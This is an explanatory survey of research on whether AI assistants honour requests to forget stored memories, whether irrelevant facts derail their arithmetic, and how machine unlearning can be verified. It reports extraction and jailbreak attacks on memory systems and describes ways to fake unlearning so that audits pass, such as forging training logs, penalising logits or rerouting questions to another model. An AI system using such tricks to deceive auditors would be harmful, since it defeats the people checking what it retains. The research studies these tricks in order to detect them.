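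Training can make models follow such orders more reliably. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to forget facts on request. They reached up to 95% forgetting accuracy while retaining 80% of unrelated knowledge. But the middle layers still produced the correct answer, and only the last layer replaced it. That is enough if the requirement concerns only the reply, but not if the user wanted the information removed.

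### Requests to delete a memory

If a patient asks an assistant with a stored memory to forget his home address, he probably wants it deleted, not just left out of the next reply. Deleting it should be easier than removing a record from a model's weights, because the memory is a separate database of ordinary text.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a benchmark that measures whether assistants comply with requests to forget something. It has 50 long invented conversations and 135 such requests. Some requests concern a single fact, and others a whole category, a period of time or something the assistant could infer. Each conversation has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests and everything else stays the same.

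The control is needed because a system that never stored a fact will seem to have forgotten it. Suppose a system can recall 60 of 100 facts in the control version and 45 of those after requests to forget all 100. It fails to recall 55 facts, which looks like a 55% success rate, but it never stored 40 of them, so the requests made it forget only 15. BEMULA therefore counts a fact as forgotten only if the system recalls it in the control version.

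It also checks that the system can still recall unrelated facts, can learn a new fact of the same kind, and doesn't reveal the old one when asked indirectly or through a jailbreak. The table shows five of the combinations Xie and colleagues tested. LangMem is a memory system like Mem0.

| Memory and model | Recalled the facts without a request | Forgot them on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
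|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Whole conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| LangMem, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |
| Whole conversation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% |

No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The rates are low partly because the standard is very strict. A request passes only if the system gets every related question right, including all the attacks and the questions about unrelated facts. A system with an independent 80% chance of getting each of ten questions right would pass only about 11% of requests. But the separate scores are also poor, and no system resisted more than 36% of the extraction attempts.

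Some systems failed because they couldn't delete anything, so they stored the deletion request as another message. Others deleted or withheld too much. When given the whole conversation, DeepSeek failed 81 times on unrelated facts, and in 66 of those cases it replied that it didn't have the information. Requests to replace an old fact with a new one initially appeared to succeed much more often, at least 62% of the time on the two stronger models, but the old value often reappeared when the system was attacked.

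### Deleting what followed from a message

Even a working delete button may not make an assistant disregard information. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from commercial assistants. ChatGPT brought up a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Copilot still referred to a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, because the chat history also contained it. Gemini let the user delete individual messages, but its later replies still revealed the information.

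Suppose a patient tells a chatbot which antidepressant he takes, and a week later the chatbot warns him against a cough medicine because of that drug. If he deletes only his own message, anyone who reads the warning can still guess what he takes. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore records which earlier messages were in the prompt for each reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply that had that message in its prompt, every reply that had one of those replies in its prompt, and so on. This resembles the purge in the definition of noninterference, extended to whatever the deleted message could have influenced.

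The rule can delete far too much. If every prompt includes the previous exchange, each reply depends on the one before, so deleting one message also deletes the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages. This lowered GPT-4.1 nano's score on one memory test from 84% to 79%, but improved accuracy on another test with longer messages.

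In the main comparison, the user tells the assistant ten facts about an invented person and then asks it to forget one. With the whole conversation in the prompt, GPT-4.1 nano still answered questions about that fact correctly 96% of the time, and GPT-5 nano 98.5%. With DeLLM, both figures fell to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 2% that the models scored by guessing without any memory, while accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%. In a second test, with facts about invented authors, GPT-5 nano's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget rose from 89% to 95% after the requests to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the requests repeated the facts and put them closer to the question.

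A simpler method, searching for messages that resemble the deleted one, was less selective. At one similarity threshold, the assistant could still answer 9% of questions about the forgotten facts and 86% of questions about the others. A lower threshold matched DeLLM's deletion rate but reduced accuracy on the other facts to about 26%.

DeLLM's records cover only the assistant's replies. If a user deletes "I live in Paris" but has written in another message that he usually runs along the Seine, that message stays, because he wrote it himself and no prompt links the two.

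## Do irrelevant facts in a problem change the solution?

The clinic labels the nurse's note as something to disregard, but nothing in the patient's message marks his late train as irrelevant, so the chatbot has to determine that itself. Researchers test this ability by adding a similar distractor to a problem and checking whether the model still solves it. They mostly use school arithmetic, where people agree on the answer but less easily on whether the added fact is irrelevant.

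### Who certifies that a fact is irrelevant?

A problem with a harmless distractor might read:

> Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more than she does. Liz has 4 peaches. How many apples do they have altogether?

Anna has 7 apples, so the answer is 12. The peaches can't matter, even if "they" includes Liz.

This problem is harder to judge:

> A café sells loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. We buy 10 of each. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins?

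The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60, because giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. But a careful reader may wonder why the question mentions the donation and compare only the remaining food, which gives 7 × $9 − 8 × $3 = $39. OpenAI's 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39.

The apple problem comes from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They generated distractors from templates, then checked by hand that each sentence was acceptable English and left the standard solution unchanged. A distractor can pass this check and still be odd. In one of their problems, Claire is 18, Jessica is 24, and the added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Jessica's age is still 24, but the father must have been 14 when Claire was born. A reader who notices this may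 think they have misread the problem.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoid such judgments with a benchmark called GSM-DC. Their program draws a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities calculated from it. It picks out the quantities that the answer requires, then adds others that may depend on these but never affect them. For example, a problem might say that the Arts Campus has 3 supermarkets and the Science Park has 1 more, then ask how many the Science Park has. The program can add that a third place has 2 more than the Science Park, and the answer will still be 4. This guarantees that the added quantities are mathematically irrelevant, but the problems read like lists of equations, unlike what a patient would write.

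### Two early benchmarks and a dispute

Shi and colleagues built their benchmark, GSM-IC, by adding distractors to 100 school math problems. They varied whether the distractor was on the same topic as the problem, whether it mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's numbers. When prompted to reason step by step, an early OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with distractors. It did worse with distractors on the same topic (63.1%) than with unrelated ones (80.7%).

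When the researchers then told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. On two sets of ordinary problems, accuracy changed little (from 60.3% to 58.8% and from 77.6% to 78.7%), so the instruction doesn't seem to have made the model ignore facts it needed.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder benchmark, GSM-NoOp, whose distractors look relevant. The café problem comes from this benchmark. In another problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are slightly small. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the small ones. On GSM-NoOp, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that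 the models were probably matching patterns from their training rather than reasoning.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so the post used a reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. For example, it rejected a distractor stating that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets had turned out to be worth two points, which would change his total.

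On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as it had originally. On the 117 approved problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* therefore argues that the models had reasonably guessed that the questioner mentioned the extra facts for a reason.

This is good evidence that the larger drops depended on the distractors' content, and that many distractors were ambiguous. It doesn't show that all the errors were reasonable. A language model that screens distractors may reject the ones that mislead language models, including some that wouldn't mislead a careful person, such as the detail that some kiwis are small. The screening was also unreliable. Opus, as a second judge, approved 36% of the distractors, compared with 12% for the first judge, and their agreement was only 0.32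 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection.

An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues also counts against, at least for small models, the charitable reading that models only misjudge what the questioner wants. They showed models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored a similar distractor. These examples should have helped if that reading were right, but Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

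### What newer models do

The best models of March 2026 therefore handled plainly irrelevant facts in school arithmetic almost perfectly, and companies have released stronger models since. Other recent tests found larger effects, but mostly with older or smaller models, less familiar languages or many distractors at once.

The most famous distractor is probably a sentence about cats. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for text that could be added to the end of any mathematics problem to mislead *reasoning models*, which write out long workings before they answer. One model kept altering problems until DeepSeek V3 got them wrong, and the researchers then tried those versions on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Only 60% of the successful cases they checked by hand had kept the problem's original meaning. They took three endings from these attacks: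 advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question such as whether the answer could be around 175.

In a test on 225 problems, R1's reported error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three endings led to a wrong answer. Even if the endings had no effect, a model with a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt would make at least one error in three independent attempts 4.4% of the time. Measured separately, the savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, the cat sentence by 1.0 and the suggested number by 2.0. The cat sentence therefore didn't make R1 less accurate, although the paper's summary says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

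The suggested number points to an answer, so it isn't really a distractor. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly answered 61 without the suggestion. With the suggestion added, it worked out 94, ran into contradictions and settled on 175.

The endings also affected reply length. R1's reply was more than twice as long as the original in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. Some of this is probably noise, since length varies between runs of the same prompt. The rest violates an irrelevance requirement only if the requirement covers the length of the reply as well as the solution.

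GSM-DC tests how much accuracy falls as the number of distractors grows. Yang, Huang and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every equation in it was right and used only quantities that the model had already worked out. On five-step problems, Grok 3 Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less. Both models date from early 2025, and their low scores with one distractor suggest that the strict marking and unusual format also made the test difficult.

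In the same study, a small Llama model learned to ignore distractors without becoming worse at ordinary problems. After training on problems without distractors, it solved 82% of problems without distractors but only 36% of those with them. After training on problems with many distractors, it solved 82% of problems without distractors and 78% of those with them. These figures are for problems no longer than those in its training. On longer problems, both versions solved 20% or fewer.

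Two studies of math problems in Bangla found that irrelevant facts, or distractors, greatly reduced accuracy. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when a problem contained two distractors. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. Ordinary models did even worse. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. The most disruptive distractors gave numbers for another person or thing. These results may not carry over to English, because a model that reads Bangla less well than English may find it harder to tell what each number refers to.

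### Long prompts and retrieved documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, including some useless ones. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia passages. They kept both passages in the prompt and added paragraphs that didn't help answer the question. The table shows the share of correct answers.

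| Paragraphs added | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 72% | 72% | 42% |
| 2 | 70% | 62% | 74% | 42% |
| 4 | 44% | 40% | 50% | 32% |
| 6 | 22% | 30% | 26% | 22% |
| 8 | 18% | 24% | 22% | 18% |

Two extra paragraphs did little harm to three of the models, but with eight extra paragraphs, every model lost more than half of its correct answers. These are small models without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so today's chatbots probably do much better.

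A model might ignore irrelevant text only because it looks different from the rest of the prompt. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) prevents this by extending the diagram of the calculations behind an arithmetic problem to generate padding that looks just like the useful text.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, on simple arithmetic with distractors. The model attended much more to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation, and a more confusing problem could cause both the extra attention and the error. A model also has to attend to a fact to dismiss it.

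### How irrelevant text lowers the right answer's score

Kukreja and colleagues also looked for the cause inside five models: the four in the table and the older GPT-2 XL. They gave each model a question such as "The capital of Germany is", with or without an unrelated sentence in front, and measured the *logit* of the right next word. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They illustrate the effect with these results:

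| Text placed before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as a false statement about Germany did. The sentence about France contains no information about Germany but raised the logit, presumably because it shows what kind of answer should follow.

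A fall in the right answer's logit can overstate the harm done by an irrelevant fact, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If every logit falls by 1, the probabilities stay the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average, but lowered its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. An irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered the lead by 1.20, which cuts the right answer's odds against that competitor by about 70%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the short sentence increased the lead by 0.33.

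The researchers then looked for the attention heads involved. They gave each head h the score

s(h) = average of a × max(0, D₀ − D₁),

where a is the share of its attention that the head pays to the irrelevant text, and D₀ and D₁ are its direct contributions to the right answer's logit without and with that text. For example, a head that pays 30% of its attention to the text, and whose contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3, scores 0.06. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest scorers *intrusion heads*.

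These heads copied material from the irrelevant text, which made words like "computers" more likely but barely lowered the right answer's logit directly. That logit fell mainly because the heads passed on less support for the right answer from the rest of the prompt, including the question.

To test whether the heads matter, the researchers used activation patching to restore the outputs of twenty heads to what they were without the irrelevant text. In four of the models, this reversed between 18% and 93% of the fall caused by a short irrelevant sentence, while patching random heads reversed less than 5%. The sentence caused no fall in Qwen.

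They also blocked about ten heads in each model from attending to the added text. Across four tasks, including HotpotQA and GSM-DC, this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. But someone has to mark which part of the prompt to block. When a prompt contained both a useful sentence and an irrelevant one, blocking both made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. The average also leaves out cases where irrelevant text had helped. On one set of medical questions, adding an irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and blocking the heads lowered it to 57%.

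### Separating content from length and position

A distractor makes the prompt longer and shifts the text around it, so it may lower accuracy regardless of its content. To separate the effect of the content from the effect of the added text, a tester needs a version of the prompt with neutral filler of the same length in the same place. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with no addition, 80% with filler and 78% with a distractor. Then 10 of the 12 percentage points lost come from adding text, and 2 come from the distractor's content.

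Kukreja and colleagues ran this control on the intrusion heads. Compared with filler of the same length, the irrelevant text still made its own words more likely. But much of the drop in the heads' support for the right answer disappeared, and a clear drop remained only for long paragraphs in Qwen and GPT-2 XL. Much of the apparent distraction by content was therefore caused by adding any text at all.

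They also moved the irrelevant text to the middle of the question or after it, and the damage stayed about the same. They conclude that the damage depends on content rather than position. The result suggests that position matters little, but it can't show that content matters, because every version included the irrelevant text.

In these tests, the damage grew with the length of the irrelevant text only up to about 50 tokens, though the lengths tested went up to 300. In the HotpotQA tests, by contrast, eight irrelevant paragraphs did far more harm than two. This may be because a model can name Germany's capital from memory but has to find two passages among ten to answer a HotpotQA question.

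The researchers also varied the subject of the irrelevant text. Sentences about physics, another country's geography and a different fact about the country in the question all lowered the right answer's logit, so irrelevant text can have this effect even when it has something in common with the question.

GSM-DC doesn't separate the effect of the distractors' content from the effect of added length, since a problem with fifteen distractors is also much longer than a problem with one. As with paraphrase baselines, the cause matters to a developer deciding what to fix, though it makes no difference to a patient whose diagnosis changed.

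### Accuracy and invariance

Most of these studies report accuracy, which is a poor measure of whether the model treated a fact as irrelevant. If a distractor turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. Accuracy also doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another, so a tester should report the flip rate as well.

Accuracy can also fall when the distractor has no effect. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 problems and has an even chance on each of the other 20. It will solve about 90 on the first run. If the tester keeps only those 90 and runs them again unchanged, the model will solve about 85 of them, or 94%. Accuracy on the kept problems starts at 100%, so it can only fall. GSM-IC has a milder version of this flaw because Shi and colleagues included only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. They ran the model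 at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the drop, but even a harmless rewording might have caused some of it.

The size of the drop also depends on how the tester chooses distractors. Random choice measures how often an ordinary irrelevant fact causes an error, while using the worst distractor for each problem tests whether any in the pool can cause one. In GSM-IC, code-davinci-002 solved 72.4% of the versions with distractors, but it solved all of the roughly 40 tested versions for only 6% of the problems. Even a model with an independent 99% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 for only 67% of the problems.

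The choice of irrelevant words can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added phrases without content to the questions given to a question-answering model. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% when the phrases were built from words the model was known to react to, but only to 27.1% when they were built from other words.

Kukreja and colleagues normally picked the most damaging irrelevant sentence for each question. When they instead used a random sentence, one of middling effect or the same sentence throughout, they found the same pattern inside the models but less damage. Their effect sizes therefore reflect bad cases rather than typical ones. The clinic needs to test with random sentences to estimate how many diagnoses irrelevant facts will change in an ordinary week. It needs to test with the most damaging sentences if its chatbot reads web pages,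 because strangers can choose what those pages say.

Neither version shows whether the model would use the same fact when it matters. One distractor that passed the screening in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* was a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, which was irrelevant only because the customer wanted fewer. A tester could keep that sentence and raise the order to 60. A model that checks whether the discount applies would then use it, while a model that had learned to skip such sentences would calculate the full price.

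## How can one tell that a model no longer depends on deleted training data?

The clinic can test the influence of the nurse's note by deleting it from the prompt and running the chatbot again. This doesn't work for the record that the woman asked the developer to delete, because training on it left traces in the chatbot's weights. To test that record's influence, the chatbot has to be compared with a model trained on everything else. No one has trained that model, and doing so might cost as much as building the original chatbot did.

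A developer who can afford to retrain the model without the deleted data doesn't need a test, since it can deploy the retrained model. Unlearning methods are for developers who can't afford this, and they adjust the existing weights to resemble those the retrained model would have had. The tester therefore usually has no retrained model to compare with the result.

### Retrain equivalence

Call the training data D and the forget set F. Training involves chance, because the program picks the starting weights and the order of the records at random, so two runs on the same data give different models. The strict form of *retrain equivalence* therefore compares distributions. It requires that

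Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(D without F)

produce each possible model with the same probability. As Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, agreement on a finite set of prompts doesn't establish this.

This criterion applies a counterfactual test to a training run instead of a reply. After unlearning, the chatbot should behave as if it had been trained without the deleted records. It can fail by forgetting too much as well as too little, because it must keep whatever the other records would have taught it.

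*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) describes a scheme called SISA that meets the strict form without full retraining. The developer splits the data into, say, twenty parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete the woman's record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and each model learns from only a twentieth of the data.

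Many methods aim for a looser version with two tolerances, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. With δ at zero, no probability may differ by more than a factor of e^ε. A positive δ allows rare exceptions, such as an output that the retrained model would never produce.

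The limit also applies to anything the models write. Suppose a retrained chatbot would mention a certain complication to a patient 10% of the time, counting the randomness of both training and sampling. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, the unlearned chatbot may mention it between 3.7% and 27% of the time. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. Its last column assumes that an observer sees one model, which is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and must guess which it is.

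| ε | Largest ratio allowed | Observer's best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

An unlearning method is *certified* if somebody has proved such a bound for it. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that most of these proofs assume the training error is shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of neural networks, and that only a handful of recent methods avoid this assumption. Their definition also lets the reference be any procedure that uses only the remaining data. A developer who threw the model away and returned random weights would therefore satisfy it perfectly, so somebody still has to check that the unlearned model works.

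### How differential privacy differs

*Differential privacy* applies the same inequality to the original training, comparing a run that includes a given record with one that doesn't. If the developer had trained the chatbot this way with a small ε, the woman's record would have had little influence on the model, which would already be close to one retrained without it.

Differential privacy's guarantee weakens as deletion requests accumulate. An ε of 0.1 for one record becomes 5 for fifty, which raises the largest allowed ratio from 1.1 to 148. Certified unlearning, by contrast, must keep its stated ε for a forget set of any size. Xu and colleagues add that differential privacy limits the influence of training data but doesn't carry out a later request to remove specific data.

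### Why the final weights can't prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a patient can't tell from a model's new weights whether it still depends on her deleted record, because a developer can reach the same weights with or without that record.

Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a batch of records. Suppose the woman's record would raise a certain weight by 5 and another patient's would raise it by 3, so the weight goes up by 4. Two other patients' records, which would raise it by 2 and 6, would have produced the same step. The developer can therefore replace every batch in its training log that contains her record with such a substitute and, without changing the weights, present the result as a run that never used her data. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

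In a model with thousands of weights or more, a substitute batch will rarely match exactly, but the auditor has to tolerate small mismatches because different hardware rounds numbers differently. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found substitutes by trying random batches. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about one millionth. Larger batches made forging easier, since averages over many records tend to be similar.

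They conclude that a developer can claim only to have run a particular procedure, and that outsiders need a way to check this claim. Even a certified method needs evidence that the developer used it. The argument is strongest against definitions that compare one set of weights with another. The definition based on distributions already concerns procedures, so nobody can check it by looking at a single model.

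Forging may be harder than this suggests. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier work that found exact forging unrealistic because tiny rounding errors grow during training. It also proves that, for some simple models, the set of data able to forge a training step shrinks in proportion to the auditor's tolerance. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known forging attacks.

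### Testing the procedure

If the claim concerns a procedure, a tester can run that procedure many times on data of their own choosing. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that works like this:

1. Take a pool of candidate records, and pick half of them at random.
2. Train a model on that half plus the data to be kept, then unlearn that half.
3. Guess from the finished model which candidates it had trained on, abstaining on the doubtful ones.
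4. Repeat, and convert the share of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right only half the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, they were right far more often for methods without a certificate. Further training on only the kept data gave a lower bound on ε of 81.5. *Gradient ascent*, which increases the error on the forget set, gave 79.5, even after the developer's usual further training. An ε of 80 allows ratios above 10³⁴, so these methods provide no meaningful guarantee.

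The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method whose certificate covers only convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions. Two methods whose proofs cover neural networks had much lower bounds, and for one of them the bound stayed near zero.

That near-zero bound doesn't prove deletion. It stayed near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues weakened the method's guarantee to an ε of 100,000, so either the method removes far more than it guarantees or the audit misses a lot. The bound also depends on the data, since gradient ascent had a bound of 79.5 on the images but only 0.17 on text from Shakespeare. Auditing each uncertified method took dozens of rounds of training and unlearning, which would be too expensive with a large language model.

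### The order of training

Most large language models are trained in stages, for instance on general text, then on instructions, then on safety. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that staged training is a problem for *local* unlearning methods, which compute their updates from the forget set alone. Local methods are popular because the computation they need doesn't grow with the rest of the data.

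Suppose two models, each with a single weight, learned from the same data in different orders and ended up with weights of 1.00 and 1.02. Gradient ascent on a squared error moves each weight away from its best value, and moves it faster the further away it is. If each step widens the gap between the models by 10%, fifty steps widen it from 0.02 to about 2.3.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more weights than data points. Let d be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on a test set. After enough steps t of gradient ascent,

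d ≥ c(1 + ρ)^(2t),

where c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the size of the steps. The models drift apart exponentially, so they can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

Even if each model had its own target, retrained in that model's own order, the two targets would be a fixed distance apart, so enough steps would still take at least one model far from its target. But developers usually stop gradient ascent early because it eventually ruins any model, and the theorem does not rule out both models succeeding over a few steps.

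The experiments therefore used short runs. Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in separate stages on instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, kept the other stages in the same order, and then unlearned the refusals. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusing fell after one pass of gradient ascent.

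| Position of the refusals in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 7.2 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 8.2 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

The results of two gentler local methods, NPO and SimNPO, also depended on the order. In 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. Side effects also varied with the order, and in the two largest models the change in accuracy on school mathematics could differ by 20 percentage points or more.

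The training order also affected whether forgetting extended beyond the targeted wording. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.2 3B learned two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, along with a refusal, and then unlearned one of the wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of six training orders, while both became less likely in the other two.

These experiments didn't include a retrained model, so they show that the outcome depends on training history but not how far any outcome was from what retraining would have produced. Yu and colleagues also excluded methods that use the kept data, prepare for deletion during training (as SISA does), or come with a certificate. They conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence. A developer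 that wants retrain equivalence should therefore keep records of how it trained the model or be prepared to use the rest of the data.

### Comparing with a model that was retrained

With small models, researchers can repeat the training without the deleted data and compare the result with the unlearned model. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep, to nine open models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They also built a *matched reference* for each by repeating the same training without the facts to forget. They used five random seeds per model, which gave 45 cases, and tried 820 unlearned versions across them.

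A common criterion is whether an unlearned model matches the reference model on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the unlearned models that did well by this criterion and tested them on new paraphrases. On average, the error on the supposedly forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than on facts the model had never learned. A *nat* is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of 2.82 nats is a factor of about 17 in probability, so much of the knowledge remained.

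These versions scored well on the criterion because several popular methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, lower the probability only of the specific wordings they are applied to. When the wording changed, between 77% and 87% of the versions from such methods still showed signs of the facts they were meant to forget. Methods that edited the weights more directly made the model forget the facts across wordings, but did more damage to the facts it was supposed to keep.

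The retrained reference model also varies from run to run. Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining three times for one model in each of five families. For nine facts in ten, the results differed by no more than 0.82 nats in the steadiest family and 2.92 in the least steady. This variation is the noise floor for unlearning, and no test should require a closer match than two retrainings achieve with each other. The 2.82-nat figure is still informative because it averages 948 measurements from a comparison in which chance differences should largely cancel.

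They had planned to certify a version if it passed a check for leftover knowledge and stayed under two fixed limits on damage to everything else. The matched reference, which is the correct answer by construction, met all three conditions in only 1 of 45 cases. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, met the limit for remembering the kept facts in only 4, because models of this size had never learned those facts that well. Anyone designing such a test should therefore run a retrained model through it before setting the pass marks.

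With limits set from the reference and its noise, 38 of the 820 versions passed. But 29 of those came from the Qwen family, which had the widest tolerance because its retraining was noisy. Only 4 versions passed when every family had to meet the tightest tolerance.

Yang and Yeung then tried to fool their own tests. They subtracted 10 from the original model's logits for the answers meant to be forgotten, which made those tokens about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. The model still contained all the information, but in 12 of 45 cases it passed every test of its outputs because the penalty happened to bring the answers close to where the reference had them. In a more elaborate trick, they sent any question about a subject meant to be forgotten to an older model that had never learned the facts. The check for leftover knowledge detected this in 35 of the 45 cases.

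That check compares the forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned, so it doesn't need the reference. It fails when the forgotten facts can be guessed from the remaining data. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, a model retrained without some of the authors could still guess much about them from the style of the others. The check therefore rejected every unlearned version, since none could do as poorly on the forgotten facts as a model does on entirely new questions. The woman's record raises the same problem if her diagnosis is easy to guess from hundreds of similar patients.

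### Outputs or internal states

Developers could use such tricks on purpose. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested two on image classifiers. To fake the deletion of a whole category, they retrained only the final layer so that it gave confused answers for those images. To fake the deletion of single images, they intercepted exact copies of them and returned the model's predictions for other images from outside the training data.

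They submitted these models to three verifiers that use only the models' outputs. The first checks accuracy. The second uses *membership inference*, a way of estimating whether an image was in the training data based on how confidently the model classifies it. The third compares predictions from before and after the supposed deletion. On average, the verifiers accepted 97.0% of the faked category deletions and 97.7% of the faked image deletions.

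Zhou, Zhu and Liu's own verifier, RUV, runs both the original and the unlearned model and compares their activations. It uses four measures:

- which parts of a layer respond most to an image
- how far the image's activations have moved
- whether the image still has the same nearest neighbours among other images
- how well it still fits in with images of its own category

RUV accepts a deletion if at least two of these changed more for the deleted images than for comparable kept ones. The comparison matters because any further training shifts activations somewhat. RUV was correct on 98.9% of category deletions and 94.9% of image deletions, and it rejected over 99% of the fakes.

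The fakes were easy for RUV to detect, though, because they barely changed the activations. A harder control used copies of the original model trained further on the images it should have forgotten, which changes their activations but strengthens the memory. RUV still rejected about 97% of these models for categories and 93% for single images. It was worse at detecting incomplete deletion. When the developer had removed only three quarters of the requested images, RUV accepted the deletion 84% of the time for categories and 65% for single images.

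RUV also tests whether the activations changed in a way typical of unlearning, not whether they match those of a retrained model. It needs the original model and assumes that developers submit the same model they offer to customers. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well RUV would work on a chatbot.

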